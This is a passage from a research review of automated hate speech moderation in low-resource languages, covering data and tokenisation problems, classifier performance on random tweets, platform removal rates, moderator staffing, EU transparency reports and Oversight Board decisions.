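To save money, researchers often run posts through an existing toxicity or sentiment tool and have people label only those that look negative. This carries the tool's mistakes into the new dataset. A Swahili specialist in Kenya said that Perspective API applied American standards. "Dawg" is a friendly form of address in the United States but disrespectful in Kenya, where "fat" can be a compliment. If the tool misses a Kenyan insult, annotators may never see it, and a classifier trained on their labels will not learn it.

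Annotators also need to know local insults. A Tamil specialist said people in India use "shuttlecock" as an insult for Muslim women who wear a burka. The researcher's team recognised such terms because it included feminist activists, specialists in gender studies and survivors of harassment. Few teams can pay for this kind of help. A lecturer in Peru relied on volunteers to label Quechua posts, so the work took months and covered only a subset of the data. Swahili researchers told CDT that they had repeatedly used students or AI tools for labelling. AI labels are cheap, but a classifier trained on them can learn the AI tool's errors.

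### Software designed for English

Before a language model can process a post, software splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, usually chosen by how often they occur in the training text. Participants said this works poorly for languages that build long words from many meaningful parts. The Quechua word "rimanqakuma" (they will definitely speak) consists of "rima-" (speak), "-nqa" (future) and "-kuma" (emphasis). If the software splits the word elsewhere, the model has more trouble connecting it with other forms of "speak". A Quechua linguist said that a tokeniser based on the language's grammar improved results significantly, but the paper gives no figures. Swahili researchers had a similar problem with mixed-language hashtags, such as the protesters' #TupataneTuesday (let's meet each other on Tuesday).

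Tamil specialists described errors in two other steps. One replaces informal spellings with standard ones, which is difficult when a spelling has two meanings. "Amma" means mother and "ama" means yes, but people write "aammaa" both as an enthusiastic yes and as a distortion of "mother" in sexist slurs. The other step, stemming, reduces words to their roots. It turned a word for nipples, common in sexual harassment, into the word for "sprout", so the classifier ignored it. This mistake mainly affects older classifiers, because current pretrained models usually skip stemming, though nearly all still split text into tokens.

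Participants also blamed word order, because English puts the verb before the object while Tamil and Quechua put the verb at the end. Word order cannot explain failures in Swahili, which has the same basic order as English.

The multilingual models that participants criticised, mBERT, XLM-RoBERTa and IndicBERT, date from 2018 to 2020. Newer ones may do better, but they too learn mostly from English text. Nicholas and Bhatia, in *Toward Better Automated Content Moderation in Low-Resource Languages* (2023), describe a "resourcedness gap", meaning that English has far more training text than any other language, and that this text is of better quality and comes from more varied sources. English made up more than 90% of the training text for some models. Online text in a small language may be poor machine translation or gibberish.

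Models partly make up for this by linking words across languages. A model that has rarely seen the Turkish words for "rain" and "umbrella" together can still connect them, because it has learned that the English words are related. These links can also cause errors in hate speech detection. The Basque word for "dove", *uso*, is often used as a homophobic insult, but a model that relies on English may associate it with peace. Similarly, an Arabic specialist said that Western news reports mostly mention "Allahu Akbar" (God is great) in connection with terrorism, so a model trained on them learns that association, although people use the phrase to express everyday joy and sorrow.

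Even a large amount of text in the right language may not resemble social media posts. Much of the Tamil in training data comes from government documents and classical literature, while people online often write spoken Tamil in Latin letters. CDT found few datasets of North African Arabic in Latin letters.

Machine translation is a common workaround, and it has the same weaknesses. Kenyan researchers said that Google Translate handled an outdated form of Sheng, a fast-changing mixture of Swahili and English, better than its modern variants. Quechua researchers objected to companies' use of old Bible translations and colonial-era texts, which contain little of the vocabulary of modern insults. A representative of one social media company told CDT that it sometimes translated Quechua posts into Spanish for review. A reviewer who knows only Spanish cannot notice an insult that the translation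 leaves out. Some users told CDT that they switched to Quechua when they expected a platform to remove the same post in Spanish.

### Scarce data or control over data

Company representatives often told CDT that moderation tools for these languages were difficult and expensive to build because there was so little training data and research. Shahid and colleagues consider this explanation incomplete. They argue that data is scarce largely because companies keep users' posts to themselves and neglect less profitable markets, and because colonial rule suppressed local languages. In their view, more data would not be enough while the software remains designed for English.

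The closure of Twitter's API supports their argument about control. People kept posting in Tamil and Swahili, but one company's decision put most of those posts out of researchers' reach. Companies' policies are another obstacle, and larger datasets would not change them. Tamil users told CDT that platforms left up caste-based harassment because policies written in the United States did not list caste as a protected characteristic.

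CDT also reports that few companies use the word lists and tools that local researchers have already made. Start-ups and vendors told Shahid and colleagues that large companies were often interested in their work only if it was free. Companies may have had other reasons for turning the work down, such as poor quality, and neither project could check each case.

Evidence from English also suggests that the problem is more than a shortage of data. Sabadin and colleagues cite a 2019 study of widely used hate speech datasets and the models trained on them, which found that tweets in African American English were up to twice as likely as others to be labelled offensive. Annotators were significantly less likely to call a tweet offensive when told which dialect it was probably in, so better instructions changed the labels without more tweets. More capable systems still helped with most languages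 in Sabadin and colleagues' own tests.

Money can help too, but Nicholas and Bhatia say neither companies nor academics have much reason to spend it. If one company pays for good public text in Swahili, its competitors can use the text for free. Academics get more recognition for work on English. Of 5,290 computational linguistics papers from 2022 and early 2023, 311 named English in the abstract and only 27 named German, the next most often named. Another 4,720 named no language, which nearly always means the paper is about English. Hartmann and colleagues similarly say researchers have failed to build their own replacement for Perspective because their field places little value on such work.

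Two earlier programmes suggest that results depend on how funders spend the money. The US defence research agency DARPA put $26 million into software for under-resourced languages between 2015 and 2020. It produced many good datasets, but the money went to large American universities and defence contractors, which built systems that could adapt quickly to any new language. Nicholas and Bhatia consider this approach better suited to basic translation than to moderation. In Italy, researchers submit datasets to a recurring event called EVALITA and compete to build the best models for them. Google has used some of these datasets to improve its moderation in Italian. Italy already had an established research community, so the same approach might achieve less elsewhere.

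The colonial explanation is weaker for some of the technical problems. Finnish and Hungarian also build long words from many parts, so tokenisation problems are not limited to formerly colonised countries. Shahid and colleagues are more convincing on access to posts and on who sets the rules.

The benefit of better access also depends on the language. Tamil and Swahili speakers already write a great deal online, so opening platform data could quickly give researchers more to label. Quechua is mainly a spoken language with few fixed spelling rules, and far less of it exists in writing. Someone would first have to pay speakers to produce and label text. The Quechua linguist in the study had approached Google about working together and said the company proposed unpaid work.

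## How published models perform on random samples of real posts

Most published classifiers have been tested only on datasets with far more hate than real traffic contains. Tonneau and colleagues built HateDay to measure how well these classifiers work on ordinary posts. It contains 240,000 tweets from September 21, 2022, with 20,000 in each of eight languages and another 20,000 from each of four countries where English is the main language on Twitter. In *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation on Twitter* (2026), Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues used 540,000 tweets from the same day to test classifiers again, check which tweets were gone five months later, and estimate how many moderators it would take to find most of the hate.

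### Hand-written tests, academic datasets and random tweets

For each language and country, HateDay tested the open-source classifiers on Hugging Face, or the five most downloaded if there were more than five. It also tested Perspective API's score for attacks on identity and small versions of two general-purpose language models, Llama 3.1 and Aya 23. Each model ranked the texts in three sets. The first was HateCheck, a collection of short sentences that researchers wrote to test known difficulties, such as telling a slur from a quotation of one. The second combined the academic datasets from the 2024 survey with similar ones for India, Nigeria and Kenya. The third was the random tweets.

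Across all models and places, average precision was 87.2% on HateCheck, 40% on the academic datasets and 9.4% on the random tweets. The table shows the model that did best on the random tweets in each place, with 95% confidence intervals for that result. It includes both figures that the paper gives for Perspective on the English academic datasets.

| | Best model | HateCheck | Academic datasets | Random tweets |
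|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | Perspective | 89.6% | 18.7% | 10.2% ± 5.6 |
| English | Perspective | 95.1% | 52.9% or 58.9% | 10.1% ± 3.5 |
| French | Perspective | 96.9% | 40.1% | 37.7% ± 6.0 |
| German | Open-source | 97.2% | 64.3% | 19.3% ± 5.0 |
| Indonesian | Perspective | – | 65.5% | 11.1% ± 5.9 |
| Portuguese | Perspective | 94.6% | 30.9% | 14.5% ± 6.9 |
| Spanish | Perspective | 96.0% | 50.9% | 34.1% ± 6.2 |
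| Turkish | Perspective | – | 31.4% | 6.5% ± 3.8 |
| United States | Perspective | – | 52.9% or 58.9% | 12.3% ± 3.4 |
| India | Perspective | – | 61.9% | 42.9% ± 5.8 |
| Nigeria | Open-source | – | 65.7% | 30.9% ± 1.3 |
| Kenya | Perspective | – | 31.6% | 9.1% ± 6.1 |

Average precision depends on how common hate is, so the columns are not directly comparable. *Classification is a RAG problem* (2025) tested several moderation systems on the English HateCheck, and its results imply that 2,563 of the test's 3,728 sentences are hateful. Ranking those sentences at random would give an average precision of about 69%, compared with about 0.7% for a random ranking in HateDay. Much of the fall from 87% to 9% therefore comes from the rarity of hate. The 9% figure is still the relevant one for moderators, because hate is just as rare in the posts they search.

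The best systems score close to the maximum on HateCheck. In *Classification is a RAG problem*, OpenAI's moderation service reached an F1 score of 0.996 when the test counted only the service's hate categories. The paper warns that such scores may not reflect performance in real deployment.

Scores on test sets are a poor guide even for choosing between models. A classifier published by Facebook scored 98.7% on HateCheck, the highest of any English model in HateDay, but only 4.2% on random English tweets. Two other open-source English classifiers scored higher on those tweets, though the margins of error overlap. The only open-source Indonesian classifier fell from 90.2% on academic datasets to 3.5% on random tweets. It may have been trained on some of the posts in those academic datasets, since only three Indonesian ones were available for testing.

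Llama and Aya did worse than the best classifiers almost everywhere, but the test put them at a disadvantage. The team asked each model about each tweet three times and used the number of "hateful" answers as the score. That allowed only four scores, so thousands of tweets tied, and the models could not rank the worst ones first. The team also used small versions of the models because it had limited computing power.

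### Results by language and country

The best model for each language scored an average of 23.1% across the five European languages and 9.3% across Arabic, Indonesian and Turkish. French and Spanish account for most of the difference. The best English model, at 10.1%, did no better than the best Arabic or Indonesian model, although English has far more datasets and classifiers.

Turkish had the lowest score. The one open-source Turkish classifier scored 1.9%, lower than Perspective, which does not support Turkish. A shortage of labelled posts can't fully explain the low score, because only English and Arabic have more among the eight languages. Unclear labels can't fully explain it either, because Turkish annotators agreed with each other more than annotators in any other language in the 2026 study.

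Among the countries, performance was highest for India (42.9%) and lowest for Kenya (9.1%). Some of this difference arises because scores tend to be higher when hate is more common, and it made up 1.7% of tweets in the Indian sample but 0.2% in the Kenyan one. Kenya had no local classifier, so HateDay can't show how much one would have helped.

Nigeria did have a local classifier, trained on NaijaHate, a dataset of Nigerian tweets. It scored 30.9%, against 8.6% for Perspective. This is HateDay's best evidence for building classifiers country by country, but it is weak. HateDay's guidelines drew on the same definition and instructions as the classifier's training data, which gave the classifier an advantage over Perspective. In the 2026 study, which labelled tweets by Twitter's own policy, Perspective had the best score in Nigeria, at only 5%, so the local classifier must have scored about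 5% or less. Each Nigerian sample contains only 50 to 60 hateful tweets, so HateDay's published margin of ±1.3 points looks much too narrow.

Perspective closes at the end of 2026, and the other models in HateDay would be poor substitutes for several languages and countries. The best of them scored 16.0% in French, 11.6% in Spanish, 13.4% in India and 1.5% in Kenya. Newer models may do better, but HateDay tested only models available in August 2024.

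### Offensive posts, quoted hate and missing targets

None of the best models in HateDay reached 50% precision and 50% recall at the same threshold. The highest F1 score was 47%, for India.

Many false alarms were insults that attacked no protected group. Among the 50 tweets with the highest scores in each sample, an average of 32% were offensive but not hateful. In five of the 12 samples (Arabic, English, Portuguese, the United States and Kenya), offensive tweets outnumbered hateful ones even in this top 50. Hateful and offensive tweets share much of their vocabulary, and offensive ones are far more common. If a classifier flagged 80% of hateful tweets, 10% of offensive ones and no neutral ones, 24% of its flags would be wrong in French, which has 2.5 offensive tweets for each hateful one, and 70% would be wrong in Portuguese, where the ratio is 19 to 1.

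Classifiers also flagged people who were quoting or discussing hate. In one high-scoring tweet, the user asked whether a political scientist had called Ukrainians subhuman. Such posts are common. In the 2026 study, researchers searched the whole day's tweets for nine phrases that openly call for killing Jews, Muslims or Black people, and only five of the 90 matches were genuine calls for violence.

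Satire causes similar trouble. *Simulating Hate Speech Cascades with Multi-LLM Agents* (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-4o on 133 posts from the social network Bluesky, three of which were hateful. GPT-4o wrongly flagged one post, which mocked anti-Muslim reasoning, and missed two of the three hateful ones. Its accuracy was 97.7%, the same as that of a program that flagged nothing.

Other mistakes involved words that differ by a few letters, or missing context. A tweet calling emigration a catastrophe got a high score, but the remark would have been hateful only if it had been about immigration. Some replies might have been hateful, but the annotators could not tell without seeing the conversation.

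To study the hate that classifiers missed, HateDay examined hateful tweets outside the top 1% of scores. In 10 of the 12 samples, political hate made up a larger share of these tweets than of all hateful tweets in the sample. The same was true of hate about gender in seven samples, while religious hate made up a smaller share in 10. For two thirds of the languages and countries, political hate is also less common in academic datasets than in the random tweets, so classifiers probably see too few examples of it in training.

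The team tested this explanation by comparing, for each language or country, the share of academic datasets that cover each target with the share of HateDay's hate aimed at it. The best model's average precision tended to be higher where these shares matched more closely. The correlation was strong, at 0.76, but it comes from only 12 cases. The best model was usually Perspective, which Jigsaw trained on its own labelled comments, so the academic datasets are at best a rough guide to what it had learned. The result supports collecting examples of neglected targets but doesn't show how much this would improve a classifier.

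### Why the studies disagree on how common hate is

The average share of hateful tweets is 0.7% in HateDay and 0.29% in the 2026 study. HateDay's average includes the four countries, while the 2026 average covers only the eight languages. Only HateDay's definition includes attacks on political groups. The table shows the samples for which both studies report a share, along with the best model's average precision.

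| | Hateful, HateDay | Hateful, 2026 | Average precision, HateDay | Average precision, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.4% | 0.19% | 10.1% | 11% |
| German | 1.0% | 0.25% | 19.3% | 12% |
| Indonesian | 0.3% | 0.12% | 11.1% | 8% |
| United States | 0.5% | 0.17% | 12.3% | 7% |
| India | 1.7% | 0.56% | 42.9% | 28% |
| Nigeria | 0.3% | 0.17% | 30.9% | 5% |
| Kenya | 0.2% | 0.20% | 9.1% | 10% |

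Politics explains most of the drop in German but not the drop in India. Religious hate made up 41% of the hate in HateDay's Indian sample, or about 0.7% of all Indian tweets. That is a larger share of tweets than all hate combined in the 2026 study's Indian sample, although both definitions cover religion. A likely reason is an extra check in the 2026 study, whose first author reviewed every tweet that at least one annotator had marked as hateful and corrected labels that did not fit Twitter's policy. This makes the labels more consistent, but the totals then depend on one person's reading of the policy.

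The table also provides a rough test of whether classifiers struggle with political hate. The share of hateful tweets in English halved, which should have lowered average precision if the remaining hate was equally hard to find. Average precision stayed about the same, which suggests that the remaining hate was easier to find. But the English samples contain few hateful tweets, so this result could also be due to chance.

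Even with the lower figures, Tonneau and colleagues estimate that people posted about 225,000 hateful tweets in the eight languages that day. Someone reading 200 random tweets a day would see a hateful one about every 19 hours in French and every five days in Portuguese.

### What Twitter removed

In February 2023, the researchers used Twitter's API to check which tweets still existed. Of the 706 hateful tweets in the random samples for the eight languages, 144 (20.4%) no longer existed. Twitter had suspended the accounts that posted 61 of them. Either Twitter or the users had deleted each of the other 83, but the API does not show which. Twitter therefore removed between 8.6% and 20.4% of the hateful tweets.

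Other tweets disappeared almost as often as hateful ones. After controlling for language and a few features of the tweet, hateful tweets were 2.6 percentage points more likely to disappear, with a confidence interval from −0.4 to 5.6. In a model with more controls, the difference was close to zero, while scams were 29 points more likely to disappear than neutral tweets and adult content was 17 points more likely. Violent hateful tweets disappeared no more or less often than other hateful tweets, with 12 of 60 gone. Unclear cases do not explain the low rate of disappearance among hateful tweets, because tweets that all three annotators called hateful disappeared no more often than those that only one called hateful.

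English had the most published models of these languages, yet 74% of hateful English tweets were still on Twitter. This casts doubt on the assumption that platforms leave hate up because they lack a classifier, though Twitter may have had private models for any of the languages.

| | Open-source models tested in 2026 | Hateful tweets | Gone after five months |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 5 | 58 | 26% |
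| Indonesian | 1 | 37 | 24% |
| Turkish | 1 | 151 | 23% |
| Arabic | 2 | 76 | 22% |
| French | 2 | 181 | 20% |
| Spanish | 2 | 97 | 18% |
| German | 5 | 74 | 16% |
| Portuguese | 1 | 32 | 9% |
| India | 5 | 167 | 19% |
| United States | 5 | 52 | 15% |
| Kenya | 0 | 59 | 10% |
| Nigeria | 1 | 51 | 8% |

The researchers found no significant difference between languages in how much being hateful affected a tweet's chance of removal. With so few hateful tweets, they could have detected only differences of at least about 18 to 26 percentage points. The study rules out very large gaps, but Twitter could still have neglected some languages. Account suspensions varied significantly between languages, although the researchers could not attribute the variation to any one language. Kenya and Nigeria had the lowest removal rates of the four countries, as one would expect if Twitter paid them less attention,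 but those rates are based on six and four removed tweets.

Removal rates have also been low for hateful posts that were selected and reported rather than sampled at random. ADL, an American organisation that campaigns against antisemitism, reported 225 blatantly antisemitic tweets to Twitter over nine weeks, and the company removed 11. After Twitter became X, the Center for Countering Digital Hate reported 300 hateful posts for *X Content Moderation Failure* and found 259 still up a week later. Both groups reported clear violations directly to the platform, so failure to detect the posts cannot explain why most of them stayed up.

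In *The Economics of Content Moderation*, Jiménez-Durán (2021) reported randomly chosen hateful tweets and found that Twitter was more likely to remove them than those left unreported. Removal therefore depends partly on user reports and how the company handles them, as well as on its classifiers.

### GPT-5.1 and the use of scores for ranking

The 2026 study found no threshold that gave both high precision and high recall in any of the eight languages. GPT-5.1 also caught a large share of the hate only by flagging many harmless tweets. This may be partly because the researchers instructed the model to treat even subtle or implicit negativity towards a group as hate. They used only one prompt, so the result doesn't show the limit of what language models can do, and newer models may do better.

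Classifiers were more useful for deciding what people should read first. Across the eight languages, about half of the hateful tweets scored in the top 3.2%. If 0.29% of a million tweets were hateful, the top 3.2% would be 32,000 tweets, including about 1,450 hateful ones. A random selection of the same size would include about 93. Moderators would still read about 21 harmless tweets for every hateful one, and they would miss the other half of the hateful tweets.

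HateDay estimates how much human review it would take to find more hate. For most languages and countries, moderators who read the top 10% of tweets would find 70% to 90% of the hate, but for Turkish they would find only 40%. In Kenya, 10% came to 19,300 tweets a day, which 24 people could read if each read 100 tweets an hour for eight hours. English would require about 6,400 people. The Kenyan figure is too low because it leaves out users whose location the team could not identify, but it suggests that a country with little traffic could rely mainly on human review.

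### How many moderators each language would need

The researchers then simulated a moderation system for each language. A classifier scores every tweet, and the system also takes into account how many likes, replies, retweets and quotes it gets in its first ten minutes. Moderators read the tweets with the highest combined scores. The share of tweets that they can read is:

*p* = *Mrh* / (*kV*)

Here *M* is the number of moderators, *r* the number of tweets each moderator reads per hour, *h* the hours worked per day, *k* the number of people who must read each tweet, and *V* the number of tweets per day. The main simulation assumes 100 tweets an hour, eight hours a day and three readers per tweet, so each additional moderator adds about 267 fully reviewed tweets a day.

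Arabic needed at least ten times as many moderators as German for a similar reduction in exposure to hate, mainly because 6.6% of original tweets were in Arabic and 0.7% were in German. A thousand moderators could read about a fifth of a day's German tweets but only about 2% of the Arabic ones. If the classifiers ranked both languages equally well, Arabic would need about nine times as many moderators. But hate was equally common in both languages, and the classifiers' average precision was 8% for Arabic and 12% for German, so moderators would have to read a larger share of the Arabic tweets.

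The number of moderators needed does not always follow tweet volume. Preventing 80% of engagement with hateful tweets in all eight languages would take about 21,700 moderator positions. The study's costs and wages imply that English, French and German would need only about 2,000 of these, while the other five languages would need the remaining 19,700 or so, despite having fewer tweets in total. The researchers say that Arabic and Turkish, where detection is hardest, drive the overall cost.

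With the staff that Twitter reported in 2023, the system would prevent 24.5% of engagement with hate on average across the six languages with published numbers. Nearly all of the benefit would go to English, French and German. Preventing 80% of this engagement in all eight languages would cost 7.9% of Twitter's 2021 revenue. Finding 80% of all hateful tweets would cost about twice as much, 16.6%. Preventing engagement is cheaper because the top 11% of hateful tweets in the random samples received 80% of the early engagement with hate.

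These costs depend heavily on the assumptions. If one person read each tweet instead of three, and read 200 tweets an hour, the cost of preventing 80% of engagement would fall from 7.9% of revenue to 1.3%. The simulation also assumes that moderators always recognise hate and act in time. It ranks tweets by ten minutes of early engagement and then counts that same engagement as prevented, using it as a proxy for the later engagement that moderators could prevent.

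The researchers compare the costs with the maximum fines of 6% of global revenue under the EU's Digital Services Act and 10% under Britain's Online Safety Act. Preventing 80% of engagement would cost 1.3% of revenue in English and 0.8% in French and German together, well below either limit. A fine could therefore make moderation in these languages worthwhile for a company. Neither law gives companies much reason to do the same for Arabic or Turkish, where the need for staff is greatest.

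### Languages outside the samples

Neither study measured a language without a catalogued dataset. The eight languages they covered made up 54% of original tweets that day. Besides Japanese, the studies left out Korean, Farsi, Thai and Tagalog, each of which had more tweets than German. The Kenyan sample was meant to represent English, so it provides little evidence about Swahili.

The models scored low in Arabic, Indonesian and Turkish, so they are unlikely to do well in a language without any dataset, though they also did badly in English, which has many. Measuring their performance in the missing languages would require native speakers and a random sample of tweets. The day's tweets already include enough Japanese, Korean and Thai for this. For a language that Twitter's software did not recognise, researchers would first have to find the tweets.

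## Company records and outside audits of moderation by language

Most of what outsiders know about platforms' moderators and private tools comes from disclosures required by European Union law. The Digital Services Act (DSA) requires platforms with at least 45 million users in the EU to publish how many moderators they have for each official EU language and how accurate their automated tools are in each. For other languages, the evidence consists of leaked documents, outside tests and occasional company statements.

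### Moderators for EU languages

X listed 2,294 moderators worldwide in its first Digital Services Act transparency report. According to DutchNews.nl's *X has just one person proficient in Dutch on moderation team* (2023), all of them spoke English, while 81 spoke German, 52 French and 41 Portuguese. Dutch, Polish, Croatian and Lithuanian had one speaker each. The moderators covered 13 languages, 11 of them official in the EU. DFRLab's *Learning more about platforms from the first Digital Services Act transparency disclosures* (2023) notes that the list included Arabic and Hebrew but not Greek or Swedish.

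Meta has far more moderators for these languages. Its *Transparency Report for Facebook* (2025) lists 7,932 people who moderate both Facebook and Instagram across the 24 official languages. The table compares some of these counts with Facebook's monthly users in the countries where people mainly speak each language. The last column shows the share of automatic removals on Facebook that Meta later reversed.

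| Language | Reviewers | Facebook users | Users per reviewer | Automatic removals reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Croatian | 56 | 2.3 million | 41,000 | 6.8% |
| Slovak | 69 | 3.3 million | 48,000 | 9.8% |
| German (with Austria) | 635 | 37.1 million | 58,000 | 18.5% |
| Czech | 87 | 6.6 million | 76,000 | 16.6% |
| Italian | 343 | 36.5 million | 106,000 | 23.1% |
| Hungarian | 56 | 7.1 million | 127,000 | 14.3% |
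| Polish | 135 | 24.5 million | 181,000 | 9.7% |
| Danish | 23 | 4.4 million | 191,000 | 16.2% |
| Lithuanian | 11 | 2.2 million | 200,000 | 8.0% |
| Latvian | 3 | 1.1 million | 367,000 | 10.2% |

Some small languages, such as Croatian and Slovak, have more reviewers per user than German, while Latvian has about a sixth as many. Latvian's three reviewers could keep one person on duty around the clock only by each working an eight-hour shift every day. Estonian also has three reviewers, Maltese has one and Irish has none. The lack of Irish reviewers probably matters least, since nearly all Irish speakers also use English.

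About two thirds of the reviewers work in Spanish (3,045) or Portuguese (2,154), although Spain and Portugal together have only about as many Facebook users as Germany. Meta's teams for these two languages cover the whole world, so many of these reviewers presumably spend much of their time on posts from Latin America.

Reviewers need language skills more for hate speech than for most other violations. In the first half of 2025, Facebook removed about 923,000 posts in the EU for hateful conduct, 49% of them automatically. It automated 81% of all removals and 94% of those for nudity and sexual activity. Meta also has about 4,600 reviewers worldwide for material such as nudity that requires no particular language, but they would be little help in judging hate speech in a language such as Latvian.

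### Moderators relative to the number of posts

Moderator counts are hard to interpret without knowing how many posts the moderators have to cover. For *Language Disparities in Moderation Workforce Allocation by Social Media Platforms* (2025), Tonneau and colleagues collected the moderator counts that six platforms published between summer 2023 and autumn 2024. They averaged each platform's counts over time and treated an EU language as having no moderators if the platform did not list it.

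The team then estimated how much people post in each language on X and YouTube. For X, they used tweets from one day in September 2022, the same day the 2026 enforcement study used. For YouTube, they used a random sample of about 26,000 videos. Software identified the languages, and the researchers corrected its estimates with labels from native speakers.

YouTube, Meta and TikTok had moderators for nearly every official EU language, but X, LinkedIn and Snapchat did not. About 16 million X users in the EU, or 14%, had no moderator for their national language, according to The Media Leader's *Social platforms’ ‘language blind spots’ in content moderation bring brand safety concerns*. The same was true of 8 million LinkedIn users (16%) and 7 million Snapchat users (7%). *Language Disparities* found that the languages without moderators accounted for an average of only 31% of tweets in the countries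 concerned, so the figure for X probably includes many people who mostly post in another language.

X had 27 moderators per million daily posts in English. Portuguese had 9% of that rate, and Arabic and Spanish had 7%, or about two per million. If each moderator read 800 posts a day, they could read about 2% of the English posts but less than 0.2% of the Spanish ones. Italian had about as many moderators as Bulgarian, although it had 78 times as many posts. This is partly because a platform needs at least one Bulgarian speaker to cover the language at all.

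YouTube had more moderators per video for most EU languages than for English. Languages spoken mainly in the Global South averaged 55% of the English level on YouTube, compared with 7.5% on X.

These ratios are approximate because the tweets date from before Elon Musk bought Twitter and the moderator counts from after. X also counted its whole team as English speakers, including people who may work mainly in other languages. Counting them as English speakers probably doesn't change the ratios much, because German, French and Portuguese speakers together made up less than 8% of the team. English is only a point of comparison, and its 27 moderators per million posts may be too few.

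### Accuracy figures by language

For the first half of 2025, Meta measured accuracy by the share of automatic removals that it later reversed. On Facebook, this share ranged from 5.9% in Slovenian to 24.7% in Maltese. It was also high in several widely spoken languages, including Italian (23.1%) and Spanish (20.6%). Meta's tools may make more mistakes in these languages, or users may appeal more often and have a better chance of reaching a reviewer who understands the post.

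The reversal rate also leaves out hate that the tools miss. A language with no classifier would have few automatic removals, and so few to reverse. Irish, for example, has no reviewers, but its rate of 6.3% is one of the lowest.

The European Commission has since introduced a standard template that asks for precision and recall in each official language. The first reports to use it cover the second half of 2025. In *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*, Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026) checked the reports of eight platforms and found that only Facebook and Instagram gave figures for all 24 languages. LinkedIn covered 22 and X covered seven. Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube reported by country instead, and Pinterest gave neither breakdown. Snapchat said it does not generally track the language of posts.

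Facebook reported a precision of 96% and a recall of 52%, so its tools missed about half of the violations. Its reported accuracy of 100% means little when nearly all posts are harmless. Reported recall was 73% on Instagram, 98.7% on X and 0.15% for users' posts on YouTube. Such large differences suggest that the companies measured recall differently. X's figure is hard to reconcile with the Center for Countering Digital Hate's finding that most of the hateful posts it reported stayed up. These figures combine every kind of violation, so recall for hate speech could be much lower or higher.

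### Gaps in the reports

Meta reports hate speech removals and languages in separate tables, so readers cannot work out how much hate speech it removes in a particular language, such as Polish. X's April 2025 report has a similar gap. *Overview of the latest transparency reports under the DSA*, by INACH, a network of groups that work against online hate, found no meaningful link in X's report between the number of illegal hate speech reports the company received and the number of posts it removed.

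The DSA also requires platforms to send a record of each moderation decision to a public database. The eight platforms in Trujillo and colleagues' study sent 630 million records for the second half of 2025. These records could show how many posts a platform removed in each language if platforms stated each post's language, but doing so is voluntary, and none of the eight platforms in an earlier study did, according to AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme on algorithms and society. The records also do not identify the posts, so researchers cannot look up the text to determine its language.

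Records of automation are unreliable too. Facebook and Instagram reported extensive automated moderation in their summary reports but marked no decisions in the database as fully automated. X marked nearly all of its decisions as not automated, although it made many of them almost instantly.

The largest omission is languages outside the EU's 24 official languages. Meta has reviewers for "over 80 languages" but gives numbers only for the official EU ones. These numbers exclude even languages spoken within the EU, such as Turkish in Germany, Arabic in France and Russian in Latvia. Most other platforms also limit their counts to EU languages. One exception is Meta's separate report on Türkiye, which covers moderation staff and their language skills.

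New protections are also limited to the EU. The European Commission has accepted Meta's promise to make it easier to report illegal posts and challenge moderation decisions. *Commission accepts Meta’s commitments under the DSA to simplify reporting illegal content* describes these as commitments to EU users, so people elsewhere, such as Tamil speakers in Chennai, have no claim to them.

### Leaked documents and outside tests

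In 2021, Frances Haugen, a former Facebook employee, disclosed internal documents that showed how little the company spent on moderation in languages other than English. Tonneau and colleagues cite leaked documents indicating that Facebook removed only about 5% of hateful content that year. This low rate suggests that most hateful content stayed up even in languages that had classifiers, though the single figure doesn't show which languages had them.

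After anti-Muslim riots in Sri Lanka in 2018, Meta hired the consultancy Article One to study its platforms' role. Article One found that Facebook had only two people to review posts in Sinhala, the country's main language. This account comes from *Meta's AI ambitions and platform integrity in South Asia* by APC, an international network of civil society organisations that is critical of Meta.

Outsiders can test a platform's tools by submitting hateful ads and withdrawing them before they run. APC describes one such test in India in 2024. Investigators submitted 22 ads in Hindi, Gujarati, Kannada, Bengali and English, with derogatory language about Muslims and calls for their elimination. Meta approved 14, and another three after minor changes.

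In the test, Meta's ad review let through openly violent messages. The 22 ads were spread across five languages, and four or five ads per language is too few to show whether the review worked better in English than in Kannada.

The result is also only indirect evidence about ordinary posts. Meta checks every ad, mostly with automated tools. A post usually appears at once, and a reviewer may see it only if a user reports it or a tool selects it. If Meta uses similar classifiers for both, a message that passes ad review would probably also escape automatic detection as a post. Users might still report the post, so the share of ads approved is not an estimate of the share of hateful posts that stay up.

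*Linguistic Inequity in Facebook Content Moderation* tested how relying on translation affects people's judgments of posts. Participants were shown objectionable and neutral posts in Mandarin and in English translation, and were asked whether the posts broke Facebook's rules. English speakers who read the translations judged the harm differently from native Mandarin speakers who read the originals. The participants were not Facebook moderators, who have training and written guidelines, so the difference may be smaller in practice.

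Reporting a post may also be less effective in some languages. A study of Sri Lanka, India and Bangladesh found that platforms left deepfakes in South Asian languages up after people reported them but removed English equivalents, according to the summary in the Journal of Online Trust and Safety's *Special Issue on Digital Intersectionality and Marginalization in the Majority World* (2026). Deepfakes are a different problem from hate speech, but reports of both depend on reviewers who understand the language.

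### English and other languages at the Oversight Board

Users who disagree with Meta's final decision on a post can appeal to the Oversight Board, an independent body that Meta set up. It picks a small number of cases and makes binding rulings. *Platform Oversight in Practice* (Chala, 2026) analysed 147 of the board's decisions from 2020 to 2025 and looked for differences between English and other languages.

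The Board has two main procedures. In a full review, a panel examines the case and gives detailed reasons. The Board issues a summary decision when Meta reverses its own decision after the Board draws attention to the case. Of the cases coded as English, 49% ended in a summary decision, compared with 28% of the others, a statistically significant difference (p = 0.010).

This could be an advantage for English speakers, since 60 of the 61 summary decisions were reversals and users got them without a full hearing. But a full review may help other users more, because the Board explains its reasoning and can recommend changes to the rules. The rulings do not favour English. In fully reviewed cases with a clear outcome, the Board overturned Meta's decision in 64% of English cases and 73% of the others. With only 72 cases, this difference could easily be due to chance.

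The finding about procedure is weaker than it looks from the p-value. The Board did not state the language in 75 of the 147 cases, and Chala coded all of these as English, so only 18 of the 93 "English" cases were definitely in English. Chala argues that this coding, if anything, understates differences between languages. But it could also create a difference if the Board states the language less often in short summary decisions than in full ones. More of the summary decisions would then end up in the English group, even if language had no effect on how the Board handled cases.

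The cases are also weak evidence of how well Meta moderates ordinary posts in a given country. More than half (80) concern only countries in the Global South, although most appeals come from North America and Europe, so the Board seems to look for cases from elsewhere.

### Meta's changes in 2025 and 2026

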